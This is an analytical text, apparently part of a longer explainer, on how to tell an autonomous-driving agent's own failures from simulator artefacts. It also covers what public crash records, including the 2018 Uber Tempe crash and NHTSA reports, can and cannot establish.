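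The program found no setting to change for two types of accident, because Apollo and LAV lacked the features to deal with them. In one, other vehicles hit the stationary car from the side or from behind. In the other, the car had no feasible route and wandered off the road.

The two methods can explain similar crashes differently. In the example where Apollo decided to yield too late, *ACAV* attributed the crash to Apollo's failure to predict another vehicle's path. In 36 of Feng and colleagues' accidents, Apollo switched between overtaking and yielding, then decided to yield when it was too late to stop. Their program traced this type of accident to a time margin for overtaking, and prevented the accident by reducing the margin from 3 seconds to 2. Both explanations could be true of the same crash, since a wrong prediction may cause harm only when combined with a particular margin.

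Feng and colleagues acknowledge that for systems without separate modules, including those trained by reinforcement learning, their method can identify only the object that triggered the accident. The analyst can still replace the agent's action at a recorded step and continue the simulation from there, much as Irfan and colleagues did when one agent took over from another. From that step onward, the simulator's assumptions determine how other road users move, and the analyst can't use the log to confirm that real drivers would have behaved the same way.

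## How do analysts separate the agent's failures from faults of the simulation?

The simulator's assumptions can also cause a crash. If a simulated pedestrian walks into a stopped car, the log records a collision, though the car could hardly have behaved more safely. A *simulation artefact* is a recorded failure that comes from the simulator, its traffic or its starting conditions. An analyst who overlooks one will search for a bad decision that the agent never made. Suspecting artefacts everywhere is also a mistake, because it excuses an agent that drives badly.

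### Five artefacts and their traces

Many artefacts come from the simulated traffic. *Log-replay traffic* repeats recorded movements whatever the agent does. *Reactive traffic* responds to the agent using a formula or a learned model.

| Artefact | Trace in the log | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The drive starts with two road users overlapping | Contact in the first frame, before the agent has acted | Compare the outlines at time zero |
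| A road user appears inside the car or right in front of it | An identifier with no earlier entries, or a jump in position | Compare logged speed with distance covered |
| Log-replay traffic drives into the agent | The other road user's path matches the recording up to the impact | Rerun with reactive traffic |
| Reactive traffic behaves erratically | A vehicle swerves or speeds up into the agent | Compare its movements with those of real drivers |
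| A rule check is too loose | A violation flag that the positions do not support | Replay the recorded human driver |

Scenes generated by a program can very often start with two vehicles in the same spot. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* describes 1,460 planned scenes with four vehicles at a rural junction, of which all but 160 had to be dropped for this reason. All the vehicles drove at the same speed, so any two with the same route also had the same starting point.

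A check for overlapping cars has to compare their positions across the road as well as along it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware, an open-source driving system with separate modules rather than a single learned policy. In two of their runs, a car cut in and the gap along the road was negative at the start (−0.13 and −0.06 metres) because the cars were partly side by side. Neither run ended in a collision, but a check of the gap along the road alone would have discarded both.

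A road user may appear suddenly because the sensors that made the recording had only just detected it. *Apollo World* (2026), on a traffic and sensor simulator by Baidu's World Model Team, includes a test that analysts could apply to any log. It requires a road user's logged speed to be within 8 m/s of the speed implied by its past positions, and limits speed and acceleration to the 99th percentile of recorded values. Only 96.33% of road users in the recordings pass, so a failure justifies a closer look but doesn't prove an artefact.

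Log-replay traffic can cause rear-end collisions when the agent drives more slowly than the person it replaces. Suppose that person drove at 10 m/s, with another car 15 metres behind at the same speed. If the agent drives at 8 m/s, the replayed car hits it from behind after 7.5 seconds. A real driver would have had plenty of time to slow down by 2 m/s.

Reactive traffic can be almost as rigid. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, the reactive vehicles follow recorded paths and adjust only their speed, using a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), so they can't steer around an agent that is somewhere the original driver was not.

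An analyst can find inaccurate rule checks by replaying human drives that are known to have gone well. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 10,240 samples in PufferDrive. The replay matched the recorded drives to within a millimetre on average and produced no collisions, yet the simulator classed 0.8% of the drives as leaving the road. Some of those drivers may have crossed the road edge, but an inaccurate map or check seems at least as likely.

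When the drivers' movements were rounded to discrete actions and replayed, 0.4% of the drives also ended in a collision, not far below the 0.6% at-fault collision rate of the best agents tested. An analyst can't simply subtract the 0.4% from an agent's collision rate, because an agent can correct for rounding as it drives, but can use the replay to identify which scenes to distrust.

### 202 collisions, five blamed on the agent

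The most detailed sorting of this kind for a reinforcement-learning agent comes from its developers. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained an agent in Gigaflow, a simulator in which up to 150 road users all run the same policy. After 1.6 billion kilometres of practice, they tested it on three benchmarks without further training. Two of these, nuPlan and Waymax, start from recorded traffic and last 8 to 14 seconds per scenario. The developers examined every collision in both:

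| Cause according to the developers | nuPlan (1,118 scenarios) | Waymax (44,097 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Start in collision (in nuPlan, also sensor noise) | 9 | 78 (41.7%) |
| Behaviour of other road users | 6 | 104 (55.6%) |
| The agent | 0 | 5 (2.7%) |
| All collisions | 15 | 187 |

In four of the six nuPlan collisions in the second row, pedestrians who did not react to the car walked into it while it was stopped or taking evasive action. In the other two, another vehicle ran a red light. The Waymax collisions in that row include vehicles that swerved into the agent. The developers mention contributing factors even for the five collisions they blamed on the agent. In one, the agent was trying to escape a vehicle approaching fast from behind.

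For CARLA, the third benchmark, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report shares of all infractions rather than of collisions. They attribute 33% to traffic jams caused by CARLA's own vehicles, 20% to pedestrians and cyclists who dart into the road, and 16% to loose checks of stop signs and red lights. The developers attribute the "vast majority" of infractions on the benchmarks to the benchmarks' limitations, but these three causes leave 31% of the infractions on CARLA unexplained.

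The review lowers the agent's crash rate in the Waymax scenarios from 0.42%, counting every collision, to 0.011%, counting only the five. The lower rate is uncertain because it is based on so few collisions. If collisions are independent, the 95% interval for a count of five runs from 1.6 to 11.7, or from one collision in 27,000 scenarios to one in 3,800. The zero for nuPlan is even weaker evidence, because with no failures in 1,118 scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as 0.27%, more than 20 times the lower Waymax rate.

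These intervals don't account for errors of judgement, which may matter more. The developers were judging their own agent, and their results section gives no numerical test for calling a collision unavoidable. If the agent actually caused 5% of the 182 Waymax collisions they attributed to other causes, its total would rise from five to 14. They published videos of all the infractions, so others can check the verdicts.

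The agent's record in its own simulator, Gigaflow, doesn't show whether the agent or the simulation is at fault for the collisions in Waymax. The agent averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in Gigaflow. The Waymax scenarios are less than 100 metres long, so five collisions amount to at least one every 900 kilometres. The recorded scenes may be harder, or faults in Waymax may have caused some of the collisions. The agent may also have become used to traffic that drives as it does, because every other road user in Gigaflow runs the same policy, though with varied driving styles.

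### Three tests of "avoidable"

Analysts rely less on their own judgement when they use a rule to decide which crashes an agent could have avoided, but three published rules give different results for the same crash.

The braking rule of Theodoridis and colleagues excuses collisions that braking at 8 m/s² could not have prevented. ReactBench-AD places each inserted object where the car's front bumper would be after a look-ahead time τ of 0.5 to 2 seconds. A car at speed v is then about vτ metres from the object and has to brake at v/(2τ) to stop in time. Braking at 8 m/s² is enough up to 29 km/h for τ = 0.5 seconds and up to 58 km/h for τ = 1 second. No car in the test drove faster than 40 km/h, so the rule excuses only the faster cars at the shortest look-ahead time.

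It also allows no time to react. With a reaction time of half a second, braking could prevent none of the collisions at τ = 0.5 seconds and only those below 29 km/h at τ = 1 second.

The detection rule from *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* classifies a collision as avoidable only if both sensors detected the other road user for about 2.7 of the last 3 seconds. The system under test, Transfuser, drives through junctions at 3 m/s, and braking at 8 m/s² stops a car from that speed in 0.4 seconds. If Transfuser had another car in view for two seconds and still hit it, the researchers would classify the collision as unavoidable and leave it out of their analysis.

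The rule can also be wrong in the other direction. A road user counts as detected if any part of it lies within the area a sensor covers. The definition doesn't mention obstructions, so a pedestrian behind a parked van could count as detected.

Benchmarks such as NAVSIM use *at-fault* rules, which assign each collision to the agent or to the other road user. These rules are meant to excuse the agent when, for instance, a replayed car hits it from behind. Theodoridis and colleagues made NAVSIM's criteria stricter, so that sideways contact with a pedestrian or cyclist counts against the agent. They also check for contact 100 times a second, because many driving models plan only two positions a second, and a car at 40 km/h travels 5.6 metres between them.

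The next table applies the three rules to three crashes. Transfuser's scanner covers 32 metres ahead, so in the 25 m/s example it would detect the slower car only 2.1 seconds before impact.

| Crash | 8 m/s² braking rule | Detection rule | At-fault rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 25 m/s example | Avoidable | Unavoidable | Agent at fault |
| Agent brakes for no reason and a car runs into it from behind | Unavoidable | Unavoidable, as the sensors face forward | Agent not at fault |
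| Car in full view cuts in 3 metres ahead of the agent, which is 10 m/s faster | Unavoidable (needs 16.7 m/s²) | Avoidable | Agent at fault |

The agent's driving caused the crash in the first two rows, but not in the third. The braking rule misclassifies the second row, the at-fault rule misclassifies the second and third, and the detection rule misclassifies all three. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the third row, noting that some of their agents' at-fault collisions happened because a replayed car cut in so abruptly that avoiding it was almost physically impossible.

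### Did the models ignore a fake pedestrian?

Sometimes an analyst can test whether an artefact explains a failure. The objects in ReactBench-AD are computer-generated, so the driving models might have failed to react because the objects looked unreal. Theodoridis and colleagues first ran a standard object detector on the edited images, and it found 99.3% of the inserted objects. They then removed the artefact by using 308 real scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle ahead and changing only the speed that the model received as its own.

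In this second test, none of the three models tested produced a safe plan at look-ahead times of 0.5 or 1 second. At 1.5 seconds, at most 1% of their plans were safe, although braking at 3 m/s² or less would have been enough. At 2 seconds, 23 to 29% were safe. Unrealistic images therefore can't be the main reason for the failures.

Further training gave even stronger evidence that the collisions were avoidable. The researchers briefly trained a version of one model, ReCogDrive, that had learned by imitating human drivers, using edited scenes in which the correct response was to brake. Its share of safe plans in the real scenes, averaged over the four look-ahead times, rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. If the same model can avoid a crash in the same scene after retraining, the scene did not make the crash inevitable.

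Two of the models, ReCogDrive and SimWAM, also have later versions trained by reinforcement learning. These scored higher on ordinary driving but reacted slightly worse to the inserted objects. During training, their developers had rewarded them for their benchmark score, using data that contained few emergencies.

### Sixty-three crashes that began almost at the impact

In a harder case from the Autoware assessment, the car drives straight through a junction at 5 m/s while another car turns left across its path. Liu and colleagues ran 99 versions of this scene three times each, and 165 of the 297 runs ended in a collision. In each version, either all three runs ended in a collision or none did, so the 165 collisions represent 55 different failures. The researchers gave the system the true positions of other vehicles, which rules out poor perception as the cause.

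The collisions fall into two groups according to the TTC when the other car began its turn:

| | TTC of 0 to 0.28 s at the start | TTC of 1.85 to 3.86 s at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 63 | 102 |
| Distance to the area where the paths cross | 1.3 m or less (some cars were already in it) | 9.3 to 19.3 m |
| Start of braking | Immediately | After 1.8 to 3.2 s in 79 runs, never in 23 |
| Braking needed to stop before that area | At least 9.8 m/s² | At most 1.3 m/s² |

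The 102 collisions in the right-hand column are clear failures of the driving system. The car could have avoided all of them by braking gently at once. Even after a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the closest car could have stopped by braking at about 7 m/s².

The other 63 crashes may also be the agent's failures, although they look like simulation artefacts because no ordinary car could have stopped in time. Liu and colleagues had excluded scenes that they calculated to be impossible, assuming the car could brake at up to 7.06 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2.87 m/s². Since braking could not have worked in these 63 runs, the scenes presumably passed because the car could have accelerated out of the way. Instead it braked in front of the turning car. If that is right, an analyst who dismissed every crash with a very low starting TTC would have missed these failures. Alternatively, the cars may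 not have started exactly where the calculation assumed. Rerunning the 63 cases with full acceleration would show which explanation is correct.

Autoware fails the test with or without the 63 runs. It collided in 56% of runs with them included and 44% without them.

Another of the tests shows that a stationary car can be at fault. Autoware turned right at a junction while another car approached on the road it was joining. Autoware collided in 36 of 111 runs, and in 34 of those collisions it was stationary at the impact, when the test ended. It had braked about as hard as it needed to, but it must have stopped partly in the other car's path. A rule that excused stationary vehicles would have removed nearly all these collisions from the count.

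Liu and colleagues also judge right of way differently from Cusumano-Towner and colleagues. In a test on a real track with simulated traffic, a car ran a red light and Autoware, which had a green light, braked but still hit it. Liu and colleagues counted the crash and argued that a more cautious manoeuvre could have prevented it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, who developed Gigaflow, excused two nuPlan collisions because other vehicles had run red lights. Both judgements are defensible, but crash rates based on what the car could have done are not comparable with rates based on who broke the rules.

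### Traffic that makes way

If collisions happen because log-replay traffic does not respond to the agent, replacing it with reactive traffic should remove them. *Apollo World* measures this effect for the software that drives Baidu's robotaxis, though the paper does not describe that software as a reinforcement-learning agent. A neural network controls the other road users by predicting how each will respond.

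| Scenes | No collision, log-replay traffic | No collision, reactive traffic | Replay collisions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 92.32% | 98.94% | 86.54% |
| Recorded traffic conflicts | 0% | 93.68% | 93.68% |

In ordinary driving, the software's collision rate was 7.68% against log-replay traffic, about seven times the 1.06% against reactive traffic. Reactive traffic caused hardly any new collisions, since 1.03 of the 1.06 percentage points came from collisions that also occurred in replay.

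However, a collision can disappear in the rerun even if the robotaxi drove badly. Baidu's team first trained the simulated drivers on recorded traffic, then used reinforcement learning to make them avoid collisions. The penalty for a collision was 10, compared with 1 for straying sideways from the recorded path. These drivers may make room for a car that real drivers would have hit. Suppose the robotaxi pulls out too close in front of another car. The replayed car hits it, while the reactive car brakes hard and avoids it. The rerun has no collision, even though the robotaxi made the same mistake.

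Analysts can check whether a replay collision is an artefact of the simulation by looking at how hard a reactive car had to brake to avoid it. If the car braked at 1 m/s², the collision was almost certainly an artefact, but if it had to brake at 7 m/s², the robotaxi probably caused the danger.

The result also depends on how aggressively the simulated drivers behave. Baidu's team varied this setting in a separate set of scenes with dense traffic. The rate of collisions with the test vehicle was 2.1% with the most conservative drivers, 3.8% with the default setting and 15.6% with the most aggressive. These rates aren't comparable with those in the table, because the scenes were chosen for their difficulty. But within this set, the collision rate varied sevenfold with a setting unrelated to the test vehicle's software. A collision rate in reactive traffic therefore means little unless the report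 also describes the traffic.

### How the at-fault share changes as agents improve

A better agent may cause a smaller share of its collisions, since simulation artefacts remain when its own mistakes become rare. Cornelisse and colleagues published figures in June 2026 that partly support this. They tested two kinds of agent in log-replay traffic on 10,000 scenes not used in training. SMART learns by imitating human drivers. The other agents learned by reinforcement learning in self-play, where copies of the same policy drive among each other, and most of them were also penalised for departing from a model of human driving. The researchers used NAVSIM's approach to decide which collisions were the agent's fault.

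| Agent | Human driving data | All collisions | At-fault collisions | At-fault share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 10 minutes | 32.0% | 25.0% | 78% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 17.9% | 12.5% | 70% |
| SMART | 3 hours | 11.4% | 6.9% | 61% |
| SMART | 30 hours | 6.8% | 3.3% | 49% |
| SMART | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 36% |
| Self-play | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 78% |
| Self-play | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 36% |
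| Self-play | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 35% |
| Self-play | 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 38% |
| Self-play | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 57% |

As SMART receives more data, the share of its collisions in which it is at fault falls from 78% to 36%. A collision picked at random from the weakest version would usually involve a mistake by the agent, whereas the rule assigns nearly two-thirds of the best version's collisions to the other road user.

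The self-play agent trained without human data is an exception to this pattern. It has fewer collisions than any version of SMART, but it is at fault in 78% of them, the same share as the weakest version. Its driving style may explain this. Cornelisse and colleagues describe it as driving very fast and swerving around other vehicles, and it finishes a drive in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the self-play agents trained with human data. This speed may give the replayed cars less opportunity to hit it from behind, leaving mostly collisions that are its own fault. Analysts therefore cannot assume from a low collision rate alone that the remaining collisions are artefacts of the simulation.

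The rise from 38% to 57% in the last two rows may be due to chance. The at-fault rates there are 0.6% and 0.8%, with margins of 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points.

The number of at-fault collisions also does not measure their severity. For the self-play agent trained without human data, 23.3% of at-fault collisions involved a change of speed of more than 15 mph (24 km/h), compared with 2.0% for the agent trained with human data. The risk of serious injury rises substantially above that threshold.

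### A decision procedure

An analyst can combine these checks, beginning with those that require the least judgement:

1. Look at the first frame. If the agent already overlaps another road user, remove the drive from both the crash count and the total number of drives.
2. Check the other road user's movements. If it appeared out of nowhere or moved in a physically impossible way, classify the crash as an artefact.
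3. If the scene comes from a recording, replay the human driver. If the simulator reports the same violation, suspect the map or the rule check.
4. Search for an escape by braking, steering or accelerating, using only what the agent could observe. If there was none, go further back and check whether a lower speed would have left one.
5. Rerun the scene with log-replay traffic and with reactive traffic of different temperaments. Repeat each run, because even unchanged reruns can end differently.
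6. Attribute the crash to the agent if it had an escape and still crashes in most kinds of traffic. If the outcome depends on the traffic, look at how hard the other drivers had to brake, and if that doesn't settle it, classify the crash as undecided.

The agent in the 25 m/s example fails at step 6. It could have avoided the crash until about three seconds into the drive, and it would hit the slower car in any traffic that did not get out of its way. The classification of the two nuPlan collisions with vehicles that ran a red light would depend on step 4, because the procedure is based on whether the agent could have avoided the collision, not on who had right of way.

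When analysts cannot tell whether the agent or the simulation caused some crashes, they have to report a range. For the Gigaflow agent in Waymax, the range runs from the 5 collisions that the developers attribute to the agent to 109, which excludes only the 78 that began in collision. This is between 1 and 25 collisions per 10,000 scenarios. An independent analyst could narrow the range by applying a fixed rule to the 104 collisions counted only at the upper end.

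Wrongly blaming either the agent or the simulation for a crash is harmful. If analysts wrongly blame the simulation, the agent looks safer than it is, and its developers may overlook crashes they should study. When judging whether an agent is safe enough to use, it is therefore reasonable to count undecided crashes against it.

Wrongly blaming the agent does more harm in training, because developers may then teach it to cope with simulator faults. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues argue that an agent could avoid CARLA's darting pedestrians only by "drastic overfitting" to that type of scene. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some agents directly in log-replay traffic, where their at-fault collision rate was 0.2 to 0.3%. The rate rose to 0.8 to 1.2% when copies of the same agents drove among each other.

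## What can be learned from the records of crashes on public roads?

Crashes of automated cars on public roads provide little direct evidence about reinforcement learning. Waymo's researchers reported in 2022 that a policy trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning was safer in difficult simulated scenes than one trained by imitation alone. *Apollo World* describes reinforcement learning only for simulated drivers. Papers like these do not establish how a company trained the software in a particular car that crashed.

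Most road cases involve systems that combine learned components with hand-written rules. These cases are still useful to an analyst of learned agents because they show how much investigators can learn from each kind of record.

### Three kinds of record

An *event data recorder* saves a few seconds of data about the car when a crash is severe enough to trigger it. A *data storage system for automated driving* records whether the driver or the automated system was in control. The developer's internal log is most similar to the event logs discussed so far.

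| | Event data recorder | Data storage system for automated driving | Developer's internal log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The car's own speed, braking and throttle | Time-stamped flags for control by a person or the system | Detections, classifications, predicted paths, plans, sensor data and video |
| Rate | 2 readings a second for 5 seconds, rising to 10 a second for 20 seconds | One entry per event | In the Tempe crash described below, about 10 entries a second for the whole trip |
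| Access | The owner, with legal exceptions | Depends on national law | The company, unless it shares the log |

The US rule for event data recorders, 49 CFR Part 563, applies only to cars fitted with one. *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, gives the rule's current status. In December 2024 NHTSA raised the required recording length from 5 to 20 seconds and the rate from two to ten readings a second. Manufacturers objected that recorders would need more memory and backup power, so in May 2026 NHTSA postponed the change. A quarter of each large manufacturer's new cars with recorders must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031.

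The recording rate limits how precisely a decision can be timed. At the old rate, a car travelling at 25 m/s covers 12.5 metres between readings. In the earlier example of the agent that never brakes, braking at 8 m/s² had to start by 3.06 seconds. If the agent had started braking between the readings at 3.0 and 3.5 seconds, readings at the old rate could not show whether it was in time. Like MetaDrive's default fields, the record also lacks the other car's position, so it gives no time-to-collision at either rate.

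The flags in the data storage system can settle a dispute about whether a person or the automated system was driving, but they don't show why the automated system drove as it did. The United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping requires a data storage system, but the United States does not. A committee of the engineering association IEEE asked for this requirement in the 2026 rule, and NHTSA declined because it was outside the scope of the proposal. The agency is taking part in work on a global regulation that may include the requirement.

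### What companies report to the regulator

The public sees few internal logs, but it can see parts of the reports that companies file under NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, a company must report a crash if its system was engaged at any time during the 30 seconds before impact and the crash had certain consequences, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an airbag deployment. A report therefore does not prove that the system was still driving at impact. NHTSA asks in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* for approval to continue the reporting, with modifications, for three more years.

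The reports cover the vehicle, the time and place, the severity of the crash and what data exist. According to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA amends standing general order on automated vehicle crash reporting* (2021), companies could ask under the 2021 version of the order to keep confidential the software version, the narrative, and whether the car was within the conditions its system was designed for. An analyst needs all three because, for instance, without the software version they cannot tell whether two similar crashes involved the same program.

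Some companies publish the narrative with small deletions. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026 with only the day and street names removed. A Waymo car in Atlanta was waiting at a red light in a left-turn lane when another car moved into the lane and hit it from behind. This description identifies the type of collision and, if the account is accurate, makes it unlikely that the Waymo car was at fault. The narrative contains no speeds, distances or detection times.

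Other companies withhold more. Electrek's *Tesla is trying to hide 3 Robotaxi accidents* reports that Tesla concealed the details of three crashes in Austin, Texas. NHTSA opened an audit in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) because Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. The agency may also see more than it can publish. Its *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) concerns another investigation, in which Tesla claimed confidentiality for an entire response, so no public version exists.

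NHTSA acknowledges that companies sometimes labelled driver-assistance systems, which a person must supervise, as automated driving systems, and vice versa. Anyone who compares the two groups over several years has to allow for these errors.

### The 5.6 seconds before the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system and an operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, used Uber's log to reconstruct what the system had detected. In the table, *lidar* means a laser scanner.

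| Time before impact | Speed | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle, by radar | No path |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Unknown object, by lidar | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
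| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the SUV's path; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | Audible alert and plan for a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

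The system detected the woman early enough but did not work out where she was going. Whenever it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated an unknown object as stationary, and it normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to follow that lane. A person walking across the road fitted neither assumption. If the system had kept her earlier positions, it could have used her steady movement towards the SUV's lane to predict her path.

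According to the log, the SUV slowed in the last two seconds for a right turn at the next junction, following a plan the system had made 3.6 seconds before impact. An analyst with only an event data recorder could easily have mistaken this for late braking in response to the pedestrian.

### Unavoidable under whose limits?

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation requiring deceleration greater than 7 m/s² or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³. The system then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to act. If the permitted braking could still prevent the crash after that second, the system would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. It was not designed to brake as hard as possible just to reduce the severity of an impact.

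The logged speeds put the SUV about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. They also allow a rough calculation of when it would have had to start braking to stop before that point:

| Assumed braking | Latest start before impact |
|---|---|
| 7 m/s², built up at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits) | About 2.2 s |
| 7 m/s² at once | About 1.5 s |
| 9 m/s² at once (police estimate of what the SUV could do) | About 1.1 s |

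By the time the system recognised the emergency, braking within Uber's limits could not have prevented the crash, and this had been true for about a second. Full braking at that point might just have stopped the SUV in time, although real brakes need a moment to build up pressure. The point at which the crash became unavoidable therefore depends on whether an analyst uses the car's braking limits or the software's. Using the software's limits would hide the effect of its restrictions.

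Judging by the same figures, the one-second suppression was probably not the main reason for the high impact speed. If the SUV had begun to brake at 1.2 seconds but kept to the 5 m/s³ limit, it would still have hit the woman at more than 30 mph, instead of 39. After the crash, Uber removed the suppression and raised the limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit and the same maximum braking, the impact speed would have been roughly 25 mph.

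### What the log could not explain

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, lets readers separate the recorded events from Uber's explanations of them. The next table adds findings from the main report.

| Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The pedestrian's classification and predicted path kept changing | Uber's log |
| The software dropped her earlier positions at each change | Uber's account of the design |
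| No emergency braking followed the recognition of the emergency | Uber's log |
| A rule suppressed braking because Uber feared false alarms | Uber's account of the design |
| The operator looked down until about one second before impact | Video from inside the car |
| The operator was streaming a television show | Phone records |
| Uber rarely checked how attentively its operators worked | Inquiries at the company |

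Without the design description, an analyst might have blamed the missing second on a slow computer or faulty brakes. Because of a communication delay, investigators also could not tell from the log whether the gradual slowdown had begun before the operator took the wheel.

Investigators could check only part of the log against an independent source. The Volvo's own control modules had stored 8 to 15 seconds of data, and their figures for the car's motion agreed with Uber's. The modules held no record of what Uber's system had detected, so the classifications come from Uber's data alone. Uber and Volvo each had a representative in the three-person group named on the technical report. Their knowledge was probably indispensable, but the companies were helping to interpret evidence about their own products.

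Investigators also checked the video by visiting the road at the same time of night, and found that people could see considerably further than the recordings from the forward-facing cameras showed. The woman becomes visible in those recordings only about two seconds before impact, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

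In one of two later counterfactual tests, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. From that point, braking at about 2.6 m/s² would have been enough to stop. This is good evidence that better software could have prevented the crash with the same sensors, but it does not show which change was responsible, because the new version contained many changes.

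Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off while driving. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and covered 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. Braking began 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 versions, the SUV slowed enough for her to walk clear, so it did not need the full stop that the calculation above requires. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. These three results may be optimistic, because they require braking to reduce the speed by more than 33 mph, while the NTSB gives the system's maximum reduction as 28 mph for pedestrians and 30 mph for cyclists.

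The NTSB identified several factors in the crash, including the system's failure to predict the pedestrian's path, the disabled Volvo brakes, the operator's distraction, the pedestrian's choice of where to cross, and Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Investigators needed the log to establish the first of these, but they could not have learned from it that Uber had removed a second operator from its test cars without compensating for the loss.

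### A language model reads 2,168 reports

Few crashes are investigated this thoroughly. In *CRASH*, Silva, Yasmin and Shoker (2026) tried to identify the causes of thousands of crashes from the reports filed under the Standing General Order. Their program instructs a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to decide from each report whether the automated system contributed, select a primary cause, and name the part of the system that failed. It also checks for late reactions.

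The researchers started with 7,892 reports from 2021 to 2025 and removed those with a missing or redacted narrative, which left 2,168. They kept 1,764 of 1,790 reports about automated driving systems but only 352 of 2,582 about driver assistance. Waymo and Cruise account for 63% of the remaining reports. The results therefore describe companies that publish their narratives, and a crash type that is reported more often by companies that withhold theirs could barely appear in the data.

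The program attributed 64% of the crashes to failures of perception or planning, and 57% to perception alone. About half of the crashes were rear-end collisions. To test the program, five researchers from the same group reviewed 50 cases. The table shows how often the program's answers counted as correct. It also shows the result for the better of two simple methods, which were always giving the most common answer and searching for keywords.

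| Question | Language model | Better simple method |
|---|---|---|
| Did the automated system contribute? | 86% | 54% |
| Did it react late? | 84% | 46% |
| What was the primary cause? | 76% | 44% |
| Which part of the system failed? | 46% | 22% |

The best-known figure, 86%, concerns whether the system contributed at all. The claim about perception and planning depends on the last row, where the program was right less than half the time. With only 50 cases, the 95% intervals are also wide, at about 74 to 93% for the first row and 33 to 60% for the last.

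The scoring was also generous. Two reviewers judged each case, and an answer counted as correct if either accepted it. If each reviewer independently accepted 63% of the answers, 86% would pass. Reviewers agreed with each other in only 53 to 67% of cases, depending on the question. They also worked from the same text as the program, so their approval shows that an answer was a reasonable reading of the report but doesn't confirm what happened inside the car.

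Reviewers found that up to 68% of the reports did not contain enough information to say definitely which part had failed, yet the program named perception as the failed part in 1,245 of the 2,168 crashes. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the reports often omit timing, sensor behaviour and internal decisions. A better language model could not recover these missing details.

The program found that late detection or a late decision by the automated car may have contributed to 583 of the rear-end collisions, more than half. This is plausible where the automated car ran into another, or braked abruptly because it had noticed something too late. But in many rear-end collisions another driver hits the automated car. Uber's records for the 18 months before the Tempe crash list 37 incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The car's internal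 log could show whether it had braked for a good reason, which a short narrative usually cannot.

The Tempe crash shows how this approach could misidentify a cause. The system had tracked the pedestrian for 5.6 seconds, and much of the problem lay in predicting her path. A typical narrative might have reported only that an SUV in autonomous mode struck a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk, and a reader would probably have guessed that the system failed to detect her. The program's list of parts includes perception, planning, control, software, hardware and handover to a person, but has no separate entry for prediction.

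Narratives can support simpler claims, such as which vehicle was moving, where the cars touched and how often a type of collision occurs among the companies that publish. Investigators can also use them to decide which logs to request. NHTSA uses the reports this way and may follow up with a special investigation or a request for recorder data.

### Would a human driver have hit the child harder?

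On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with no one inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the girl came out from behind a tall SUV, and that the car detected her at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The company said the difference demonstrated its system's "material safety benefit".

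Waymo's claim is based on a counterfactual rerun of the crash with a human driver in place of the automated one. Its statement does not give the reaction time or braking used in the model, but the three speeds can be used to estimate how much later the human brakes. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², the human starts only about a quarter of a second after the car, which is a believable difference.

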